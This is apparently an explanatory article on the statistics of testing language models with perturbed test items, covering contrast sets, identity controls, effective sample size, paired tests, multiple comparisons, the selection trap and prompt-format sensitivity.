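CheckList also lets testers write a sentence with slots for parts such as the verb and the object, and then generates every combination of words for those slots. In a trial, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

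### Why invariance tests are not enough

Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT, a small language model by today's standards, after training it to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. It was about 91% accurate on the standard test. Swapping the order of the two questions should not change the answer, and it did so in only 4.4% of cases. But BERT failed 98% of items like "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" paired with "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?", which have different meanings. A model that ignored the words "before" and "after" would still have done well on the swaps.

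In the extreme case, a program that always prints 19 passes every possible invariance test for the pen problem. It scores 90% on a suite of nine invariance tests and one answer-changing test. A model that has memorised the old answer gets the same result as long as the rewording still triggers recall, so adding more paraphrases makes the score look more reliable without making it better evidence of the skill.

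Invariance tests are the most common kind. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers, and the relations most often required an equivalent answer. They then tested three language models on 36 of the relations, using about 561,000 groups of related inputs. In about 27% of the groups, the answers satisfied the relation even though the original answer was wrong.

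A better design tests models on both changed numbers and paraphrases. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that solved school mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning had memorised the answers. They selected the problems that a model had solved this way at least once in ten attempts. They reasoned that a model relying on recall would repeat the old answer after one number was changed and might fail after a paraphrase, while a model that worked out the answer would adjust to the new number and still solve the paraphrased problem.

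The largest model, tested in English without written reasoning, answered 81% of the paraphrased problems correctly at least once in ten attempts. This score alone doesn't show that memorisation played little part. When one number was changed, the model still gave the old answer on 32% of the problems, or 20% when it could write out its reasoning.

Liu and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds on memorisation, because about 10% of their edits left the correct answer unchanged. The success on paraphrases is evidence against recall of the exact wording. The paper also takes it as evidence against surface pattern matching, but the paraphrases kept all the original numbers, and a model could have recognised the problems from those.

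A model that changes its answer after every edit, relevant or not, will pass an answer-changing test that checks only whether the answer changed. The tester should therefore require the correct new answer, 29, rather than accept anything other than 19, and should keep some invariance tests in the suite.

### Contrast sets

A neighbouring instance is a different problem of the same kind that closely resembles the seed item. A contrast set is a small group of neighbouring instances, written by experts, most of which have a different correct answer from the seed. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a benchmark's creators should write its contrast sets, since they know best what it is meant to test.

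Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set in terms of distance from a seed item *x*, whose correct answer is *y*. Let *d*(*x*, *x*′) measure how different another item *x*′ is from *x*. The neighbourhood of *x* is every pair (*x*′, *y*′) for which *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε, where *y*′ is the correct answer to *x*′ and ε is a small limit. A contrast set is any sample from this neighbourhood, usually chosen so that *y*′ ≠ *y*. In practice, they rely on expert judgement to decide what counts as a small but meaningful change.

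A model's score on contrast sets is its consistency, the share of sets in which it answers every item correctly. In the published results, each set includes the seed item. A contrast set for the pen problem might contain the seed (19), a version where Mia finds 5 pens (29), and one where she gives away 5 pens from each box (4). A model that always answers 19 would have 33% accuracy on this set but zero consistency.

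In one of the ten benchmarks that Gardner and colleagues extended, a model judges whether a sentence about two pictures is true. One original sentence describes two similarly coloured and similarly posed chow dogs face to face in one image. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes it false. A leading model of the time was right on 76% of the original items and 61% of the variants, but it got every item right in only 30% of the 479 sets of related items.

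Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of three items, independently, gets all three right 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Consistency therefore tends to fall as groups get larger, so comparisons are fair only between groups of similar size. The picture benchmark has about two variants per seed, and if successes at the model's rates there were independent, consistency would be around 28%, close to what Gardner and colleagues observed. A model that had properly understood some scenes and not others would have got more whole groups right.

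For most of the benchmarks, experts took one to three minutes to write each variant. Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing variants by whether a particular model fails them, because the set would then reflect that model's quirks. They acknowledge that contrast sets can show that a model lacks a skill but not that it has one, because no set covers every close variant of a test item.

### Checking that a variant is fair

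Changing "gives away" to "finds" makes the seed's final question, "How many pens does she have left?", sound odd, because Mia has now gained pens. A model that answers 19 may have followed the hint in "left". Ending both versions with "How many pens does she have now?" leaves the verb as the only difference between them.

Flaws like this are common in variants made by software. Cho and colleagues examined 967 apparent failures by hand and judged 62% to be real. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed too much or too little. One misspelling edit turned "capital" into "apitpul", so a reader would probably not be able to work out the question. Other false alarms arose because a question had more than one right answer. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, and the scoring software could treat the two answers as a contradiction.

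Li and colleagues count a rewording as valid if it carries the same information as the original question, requires the same reasoning, has an equivalent answer and is clearly stated. They had people and language models rate rewordings against these criteria. For psychology questions, four groups of human raters gave the rewordings from an older method average scores between 1.3 and 2.8, while three language models gave them between 3.7 and 3.9. The models were apparently much more forgiving of bad rewordings, which is a good reason to have people review at least a sample.

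They also tried a check based on performance. They took questions that all their models answered correctly, reworded them, and accepted the rewording method if a strong model still did equally well. But the models may all have memorised those questions. A good rewording could then cause a drop, and the tester would throw out the variants that reveal memorisation.

Testers also need to check whether the variants are harder than the originals. Multiplying 37 by 23 is harder than multiplying 6 by 4, so a failure with the larger numbers may have nothing to do with recall. Testers who want to isolate recall should choose new numbers with as many digits and carries as the old ones. Gardner and colleagues compared difficulty by answering items from four of their benchmarks themselves, with each item answered by someone who hadn't written it. On film reviews, they scored 94.3% on the originals and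 93.9% on the variants. On a reading test about who or what a phrase refers to, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so some of the model's 15-point drop on that test may reflect harder questions.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) used models for a similar purpose, comparing 30 answers to each original statistics question with 30 answers to a version with added context, across 26 models. The differences centred on zero, which suggests that the additions neither helped nor misled the models on average. The paper acknowledges that individual additions may still have helped or misled them.

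Golsefid automated most of the checking. A language model wrote variants of 100 school mathematics problems, which then went through a series of filters. One filter checked that each variant kept the important numbers. Others used language models to judge whether the meaning was intact, whether added facts were irrelevant, or whether an unanswerable question was in fact unanswerable. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. Golsefid notes that the models' judgements still need to be validated against human ones.

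Golsefid also labelled each filtered variant by how severe the change was. A generator told to paraphrase heavily may change only a few words, so the label recorded the severity achieved, not the severity requested. For most families the measure was 1 − 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. If a tester adds 40 characters to a 100-character problem and changes nothing else, the severity is 1 − 200/240, or about 0.17. Testers can use these measurements to order variants by severity and see where a model starts to fail. However, the formula measures changes to the text and not to the meaning, so replacing "gives away" with "finds" barely raises the severity, although it changes the answer.

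### Repeating the unchanged question

A model may fail a variant by chance when it would have passed on another attempt. Suppose it gets the unchanged pen problem right 90% of the time. In two independent runs of that question, one answer will be right and the other wrong 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). So if 18% of answers switch between right and wrong after a paraphrase, the paraphrase may have had no effect. An identity control measures this chance variation directly.

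*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) tested whether a model's output changes when a computer processes several texts together. The experiment ran each text alone, then alone again as an identity control, and then in a batch of 32. The repeat run changed none of the model's 32,640 choices of the next text fragment, and the batch run changed 62. Without the repeat, the experiment could not have distinguished an effect of batching from variation between identical runs.

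Chance variation can be small. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 150 tasks ten times on each of three models at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from sampling. Depending on the model, only one to four tasks ever switched between right and wrong.

Chance variation can also be large, especially when software has to compare free-text answers. Cho and colleagues ran one relation that left the input unchanged, yet it failed in 10% of groups, compared with 17% for the paraphrase relation. The two figures come from somewhat different mixes of items, but they suggest that much of the apparent effect of paraphrasing was noise. Cho and colleagues concluded that chance variation was not a major concern because 62% of the failures they reran occurred in most of ten runs, but the remaining 38% seems too many to ignore.

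A model may change its answer because of the specific detail the tester changed or because of any edit at all, and an identity control cannot distinguish the two. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions altered a model's answer in 14.9% of cases. Rewording one sentence while keeping the gender the same altered it in 14.1% of cases. The difference was not statistically significant, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. Yang and colleagues recommend a placebo-like control, a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text as the edit under study. With this method, they still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

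### Keeping some variants private

Publishing the variants lets other researchers check them, but the variants can then end up in the training data of later models. The Nemotron developers found that altered test items reach training data. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues generate new variants from existing benchmarks each time they run a test.

Anyone can use a public generator to produce unlimited training questions. A model trained on them can pass the test by recalling the template, even if the numbers in each question are new. Keeping only the individual test questions secret does not prevent this, so the templates, number ranges and code need to stay private too.

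Testers can also publish most families of variants and hold back one or two. If a new model does well on the public families and badly on the private ones, its developers may have trained it on the published kinds of change, deliberately or not. But the private families may also be harder. Testing people, or a model that predates the publication, on both sets would show whether the gap was there from the start.

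When variants are secret, outsiders cannot check them for flaws like the word "left". Golsefid released the code, the prompts and the full test suite, so anyone can inspect the 4,473 variants, but any developer can also train on them. An independent reviewer can still check a private set for such flaws.

The tester can also prove later that nobody altered the set after seeing the results, by publishing a hash of it in advance. A hash is a short code that changes if the set does, and publishing it doesn't reveal the questions. Chen, Qian and colleagues computed a hash of their list of 150 tasks before the first run. Even a private set is useful only for a limited time, because testing a commercial model usually sends the questions to the company that runs it.

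## How many variants are needed, and what may then be claimed?

Golsefid's 4,473 variants all come from 100 school mathematics problems. A model that can't solve one of those problems will probably fail most of its variants too. The variants therefore provide much less evidence of how well a model does school mathematics in general than 4,473 separate problems would.

### Items, variants and answers

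A tester samples some of the problems the claim covers, some of the possible variants of each problem, and some of the answers the model might give to each variant. Luck at any of these levels can raise or lower the final score.

With *n* seed items, *m* variants of each and *k* answers to each variant, the variance of the average score is

*V*(items)/*n* + *V*(variants)/(*nm*) + *V*(answers)/(*nmk*).

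This variance measures how much the average would vary if the tester repeated the whole test with fresh samples. *V*(items) is the variation in the model's success rate between items, *V*(variants) is the variation between variants of the same item, and *V*(answers) is the variation between repeated answers to the same variant. Collecting more answers per variant shrinks only the last term, using more variants per item shrinks the last two, and using more seed items shrinks all three.

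Having the model answer each question more than once still helps, up to a point. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a test without variants where the model's success rates on different questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

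Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, though this may seem to take less computation than repeating each question. On a true-or-false question, a model that was right 60% of the time would then always be right, and one that was right 40% of the time would always be wrong. Variation between repeated answers becomes variation between questions, which repetition can't reduce. The tester is also measuring the model at a setting its users may not have.

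Repeated answers distort results most when a tester counts them as new items. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, has 225 short scenarios. Its repeated runs at temperature zero hardly varied, so counting all 6,750 runs as separate observations, instead of the 225 scenarios, would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

### The effective sample size

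The value of fifty variants of one item depends on the intraclass correlation, *r*, which is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between items. It is also the correlation between the scores on two variants of the same item. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time overall and *r* is 0.5. The model has a 90% chance of getting a variant right if it got another variant of the same item right, and a 40% chance if it got the other one wrong. If *r* were zero, both chances would be 80%.

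The sum of *m* scores on one item contains *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each *r* times as large as a variance. The variance of an average is therefore 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent scores. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this factor, the design effect, to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of scores by it gives the effective sample size:

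effective sample size = *mn* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

For 100 items with 50 variants each and *r* = 0.5, the effective sample size is 5,000/25.5, or about 196. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/effective sample size). At 80% accuracy, a tester who treats the 5,000 answers as independent will report a margin of 1.1 percentage points instead of the correct 5.6.

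| Design, with *r* = 0.5 | Answers | Effective sample size | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 variant each | 100 | 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 100 items, 5 variants each | 500 | 167 | ±6.1 points |
| 100 items, 50 variants each | 5,000 | 196 | ±5.6 points |
| 1,000 items, 5 variants each | 5,000 | 1,667 | ±1.9 points |

Even unlimited variants would raise the effective sample size for 100 items only to *n*/*r*, or 200. More variants are worth writing when *r* is low, but if the groups are large, even a low correlation makes the effective sample much smaller than the nominal one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 related prompts per group and an *r* of only 0.1, the effective sample is about 29% of the nominal one.

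Correlations in real tests vary widely. In Miller's results for a benchmark of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one, which implies an *r* of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, tested models on choosing repairs for industrial equipment. They generated 5,180 of their questions from 118 rules written by engineers, so the effective sample size is much smaller than 5,180. They put it at about 130, which looks too low. Their intervals became 3.2 times wider when they used the rule as the unit, and because width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, this implies an effective sample size of about 5,180/3.2², or 500.

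The right unit also depends on the claim. If *r* is 0.5, fifty variants of the pen problem provide about as much information about word problems in general as two separate problems would. But if the claim is only about versions of the pen problem, fifty drawn at random from those versions count as fifty independent observations.

### Comparing items with their own variants

The effective sample size above applies to estimating a success rate. To find out whether a change made a difference, the tester should compare each item with its own variants, which removes the differences in difficulty between items. For example, *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models mention in their answers, collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts, but the effective sample size for estimating a rate was only 407. Because all the models had answered the same prompts, applying that correction to comparisons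 between models would have understated their precision.

For a paired comparison, let *d* be the average score on an item's variants minus the score on the original. The estimated effect is the mean of *d* over all *n* items, and its standard error is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of *d*.

Suppose a model answers 100 original items and one variant of each, once per question, and gets 80 originals and 70 variants right. If the tester treats these as two unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the change runs from −22 to +2 points, so the drop could be chance. Now suppose 14 items went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Pairing each item with its variant gives an interval from −18 to −2 points, which excludes zero.

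McNemar's test uses only the 18 items whose result changed. If the change had no effect, each would be equally likely to move in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would then have a probability of 0.03. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that runs this test. The library also has a permutation test for averages over several variants. It randomly reverses the signs of the *d* values many times and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

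Bootstrapping by seed item estimates the uncertainty without a formula for the standard error:

1. Draw *n* items at random from the *n* seed items, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the variants and answers that belong to each drawn item, and calculate the mean of *d*.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the means is the interval.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used this method to test whether further training changes a model's tendencies, such as seeking more resources than a task needs. Each of the 30 questions had six paraphrases, and Kaplan resampled whole questions 10,000 times. Kaplan also ran an identity control, which can check the statistics as well as the model, by having 40 versions of the models answer everything twice. The 95% interval for the difference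 between the two runs excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

A mixed model, in the statistical sense, analyses all the items and families together. One version is

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b*(family) + *u*(item) + *w*(item, family).

*P* is the probability of a right answer, and *a* sets its level on the original items. *b* is the average effect of a perturbation family, *u* is how easy a particular item is, and *w* is how far the effect on that item differs from the average. The model treats *u* and *w* as random draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates the curves' widths. It can handle unequal numbers of variants per item, which is useful when filters have discarded some.

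Leaving out one of these terms can make the error bars too wide or too narrow. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. Its first analysis included a random effect for each subject but none for each question, and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test. In a test with variants, leaving out *w* can instead make the effect of a family look more certain than it is.

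These formulas also give the number of seed items needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, it is about 7.8*s*²/*δ*². In the example with 18 changed results, *s*² is about 0.17, so detecting a 10-point drop takes about 135 items and detecting a 5-point drop about 540. Using several variants or answers per item will reduce *s*², which the tester can estimate from a small pilot.

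A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a change had no effect. Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. If that interval runs from −4 to +2 points, the tester may say that the change moved accuracy by no more than 4 points. With few items the bound will be wide, so readers won't mistake a small test's imprecision for robustness in the model.

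### Testing many families

A tester with ten perturbation families will probably run ten tests. If none of the changes has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Mandujano Reyes simulated pairwise comparisons of four equally good models, and 19% of the trials produced at least one false difference among the six pairs.

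The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests, each p-value must be at most 0.005. In the simulation it reduced false alarms to 4%. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest of *q* p-values with 0.05/*q*, the next with 0.05/(*q* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is more lenient, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05*i*/*q*, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. This limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted, which suits an early search for weak spots better than a published claim.

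The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every test the researcher ran, including unreported ones. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a broad knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. The analysis was unpaired because the models' answers to individual questions were not public. A paired analysis might have found more of the gaps significant.

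### The selection trap

To check whether a model still succeeds when items are changed, a tester may retest only the items it solved. Its accuracy can then seem to fall even if the change has no effect. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each item and solves about 80 of 100 on the first run. The tester gives it variants of only those 80, each exactly as hard as the original. The model solves about 64 of them, so its accuracy seems to have fallen from 100% to 80%.

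The tester chose those items partly because the model had been lucky on them, and the luck didn't repeat. In general, the false drop is (1 − *μ*)(1 − *c*), where *μ* is the model's average success rate and *c* is the correlation between repeated answers to the same item. In the example *c* is zero because every item is equally hard for the model. If *c* were 0.5, the false drop would be 10 points, and it would be zero if the model always got the same result on the same item.

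An identity control, which is a second run of the unchanged 80 items, reveals the problem. The model also solves about 64 of these, so its score on the variants should be compared with that number. Retesting all 100 items avoids the problem, because new successes then balance chance failures to repeat earlier ones.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that editing a model's instructions changed ten results on a 42-item test, six from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. A tester who kept only the items the model had solved before the edit would have seen four losses and no gains, and so reached the opposite conclusion. In another run with the instructions unchanged, one result changed.

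In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) used the design with only solved items. They tested AI agents on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which the agents had to work out what a program does without its source code and find a hidden text, the flag. To see whether the agents relied on memory, the researchers took the challenges that each of three models had solved, renamed them or paraphrased their descriptions, and ran the models again.

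Every model started at 100% by construction. On picoCTF, the easier set of challenges, no model fell by more than 5 points. On NYU-CTF, the harder set, renaming lowered Opus 4.7's score by about 8 points, Codex's by 19 and GPT-5's by 30. Benkraouda and colleagues interpret a decline as a sign that the model relied on the changed cue. But because the models still solved most of the challenges, they conclude that genuine analysis exists alongside memorisation.

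Each result comes from a single attempt, as the researchers acknowledge, and the main text reports no second run of the unchanged challenges. GPT-5 had solved 39% of the NYU-CTF challenges, so by the formula above, a correlation of about 0.5 between repeated attempts would produce its entire 30-point fall even if renaming had no effect. The pattern across the two sets is also consistent with chance. The falls were larger on NYU-CTF, where success was less certain in the first place, even though the models could recite almost none of its flags from the descriptions alone and could recite some of picoCTF's.

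In another experiment in the same study, the researchers reran failed challenges with a larger budget, more turns or instructions to persist, and the agents solved only 10% to 15% of them. Retesting only failures has the opposite bias, since some would succeed on any second attempt. The low success rate despite this bias supports the researchers' view that resources were not the main obstacle. It also suggests that results were fairly repeatable, so chance probably doesn't explain all of GPT-5's fall, though measuring how much is real would have required rerunning the challenges unchanged.

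The trap gets worse when a tester also picks the largest drop among several families. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) labels mathematics problems this way. It includes only problems on which the model's baseline accuracy is 100%. It labels a problem "spurious" if accuracy falls by at least 25 points in any of seven families, and "robust" if the largest fall is at most 10 points.

Suppose a model's true success rate on a problem is 90% in every version, and the tester collects eight answers per version. All eight baseline answers to the original will be correct 43% of the time. When that happens, there is still a 76% chance that at least one of the seven families shows two or more failures. The tester would then call the success spurious although none of the changes mattered. Collecting more answers per version would reduce this error, as would using fresh answers to the original as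 the baseline.

### Wording the claim

Each of the three claims below about the pen problem requires more evidence than the one before it. The bounds for unbroken runs of successes come from the formula given earlier.

| Strength | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The model answers this exact question correctly at least 86% of the time at its default settings. | Twenty answers to the unchanged question, all correct |
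| Moderate | The model solves at least 95% of versions of the pen problem with other names, objects and numbers below 100, whether Mia gives pens away or finds them. | 59 different versions drawn at random from that range, with one answer each, all correct |
| Strong | The model solves at least 95% of short English word problems that need one multiplication and one addition or subtraction of whole numbers below 1,000. Rewording them costs it less than 3 points. | Several hundred separately written seed items from the whole range, several variants of each, an identity control, an interval for accuracy that stays above 95%, and an equivalence bound below 3 points |

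For the moderate claim, a tester who wants to allow for one failure must plan for 93 versions from the start. Adding versions after a failure until the result meets the threshold would invalidate the bound. The 59 successes also support only a claim about the average success rate over the mixture tested. Claiming 95% for each family separately requires 59 successes in each.

For the strong claim, 392 right answers on 400 seed items would give an interval from about 96% to 99%. The tester would still have to show that those items represent the range of problems the claim covers. If all 400 came from one textbook, the interval would apply only to problems like that textbook's.

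Every claim also depends on the settings used in the test. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the model trained on harmful advice gave the acceptable answer to questions about its own interests about 1 percentage point less often than the copy, a difference well within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. A claim of "no detectable change" was therefore justified only for the setting with reasoning on.

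One verified success, without hidden help, shows that a model can solve a problem, in the sense that it is possible. Saying that the model cannot solve it means that no reasonable prompt, setting or number of attempts would work, which no finite set of failures can prove. A tester who has seen only failures can usually claim only that the model did not solve the task in a stated number of attempts under stated conditions.

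A claim of inability becomes more credible if the model still fails with clearer instructions, worked examples, more room to reason and a different answer format. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference talk, describes models that did badly on visual puzzles about grids of coloured squares. In some cases, the models stated the right rule but failed to apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid. It was fair to say that the models could not solve those puzzles from images, but not that they could not find the rule.

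### Advice on reporting

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

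Bean and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's creators define the ability it tests, exclude unrelated demands, and sample items that represent the whole task. They illustrate the last point with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle large numbers. They also recommend checking for contamination, reporting the sample size and its statistical power, analysing errors, and explaining the limits of any reused data. They apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use it to make claims about logical reasoning.

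In a list of 14 do's and don'ts, Ivanova asks researchers to publish their materials, settings and the date of the experiment, because a company can update a model without changing its name. She also recommends testing an ability in more than one way. Success on twenty logic tasks that differ in content and format is better evidence of logical reasoning than success on one. She warns against both enthusiasm based on a few isolated successes and scepticism based on isolated failures.

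Mitchell proposes six principles: watch for one's own tendency to see human qualities in machines, test alternative explanations with controls, vary the items, investigate mechanisms, separate competence from performance, and study failures. Accuracy alone can overstate how often a model has found the intended rule. When models produced the right grid in a text version of the colour puzzles, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

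Mitchell also wants researchers to challenge each other's results more often, as psychologists do. In 2007 a study reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. Five years later, other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced only in the helping scenes, and found that babies preferred whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The original study's lead author disputed this with new experiments. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

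A claim that a model performs like a person requires data from people on the same items. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement. On average, their responses matched the official answers 69.7% of the time. A model that scored 95% on such a benchmark would match the answer key well but would not answer as most people do.

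Evaluators should also report exactly what they counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of Anthropic's published safety results for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that four of them produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt, 1.2%, but not the rate per response, which is what matters to someone who sends a prompt once.

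## How much do wording and format alone change the result?

Anyone who writes a test for a language model has to choose its layout. The pen problem might follow "Question:" or "QUESTION -", and the space for the answer might come on the same line or the next. Until a few years ago, researchers rarely reported these choices because they assumed layout hardly mattered.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that a prompt's format alone could greatly change the result. They treated a format as a set of parts: the punctuation after labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the spacing between fields, the use of capitals, and the numbering style for options. They listed commonly used alternatives for each part, then drew ten random combinations for each of 53 tasks, keeping the instruction, the worked examples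 in the prompt and the questions the same.

The spread, meaning the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst, had a median of 7.5 percentage points but reached 76 points on LLaMA-2-13B. In another case, the smaller LLaMA-2-7B had to label short passages with one of four kinds of stereotype. It was right 4% of the time when a colon followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 83% of the time without the colons. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong labels.

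The format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it would lose by at least two points in another. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A significance test on the questions can't detect such reversals, because all the questions share one format.

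### Brittlebench

Those models are now long out of date. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, repeated the exercise with later models and many more kinds of edit. They used four families:

- Word-level edits add typos or extra spaces, merge or split words, or delete small words such as "of".
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
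- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o rewrite the question with different words, different sentence structure, or both.

They applied these to six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), mathematics (MathQA), logic (LogiQA) and advanced science (GPQA). They also ran smaller tests on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks (HumanEval). The main models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, and three open-weight models from each of the Qwen 3 and Llama families.

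An edit counted as harmless if it left the right answer unchanged and removed nothing needed to reach it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word-level edits and labelled 99.8% of them harmless. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. Because GPT-5 labelled so few edits harmful, most of the disagreements were probably over edits that an expert considered harmful. The true share of harmless edits may therefore be nearer 94%, which matters because many of the measured drops are only a few points.

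The table shows the drop, in percentage points, caused by the most damaging edit in each family, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
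| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues report average drops of up to about 21%. When they padded the questions with quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by about that much, from 43.5% to 21.9%, which is no better than guessing among four options. The stronger models lost much less.

Paraphrasing hurt performance less than typos did in every model, and hardly at all in most. Romanou and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-4o rewrites questions in standard language that other models handle easily. The typos were also much more frequent than in most people's typing, with each word having a 50% chance of getting one.

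On HumanEval, word-level edits cut Qwen 3 32B's score from 37% to 1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48% to 2%. The models copied the broken spelling into their programs, writing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. An extra space that would be harmless in most English sentences breaks a variable name, so this result is weak evidence that the models program badly.

### Splitting the variation between items and wordings

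Romanou and colleagues divide the variation in a model's results between items and wordings with a standard identity:

total variance = variance of the items' averages + average variance within items.

The first term on the right measures item difficulty, and the second measures sensitivity to the prompt. Brittleness is the second term divided by the total. Here is an invented example with four items and three wordings, where 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

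| Item | Original | Typos | Padding | Item's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trains | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Coins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Tiles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

1. Six of the twelve answers are right, so the total variance is ½ × ½ = 0.25.
2. The items' averages differ from the overall average of ½ by ½, 1/6, 1/6 and ½. The mean of the squares of these differences is 5/36, or about 0.14. This is the part due to item difficulty.
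3. Within an item whose average is *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). For the four items this is 0, 2/9, 2/9 and 0, with a mean of 1/9, or about 0.11. This is the part due to the prompt.
4. The two parts add up to 0.25, and brittleness is 0.11/0.25, or 44%.

Half the items change between right and wrong across the three wordings. The model scores exactly 50% in each, so comparing average accuracy would miss this effect of wording.

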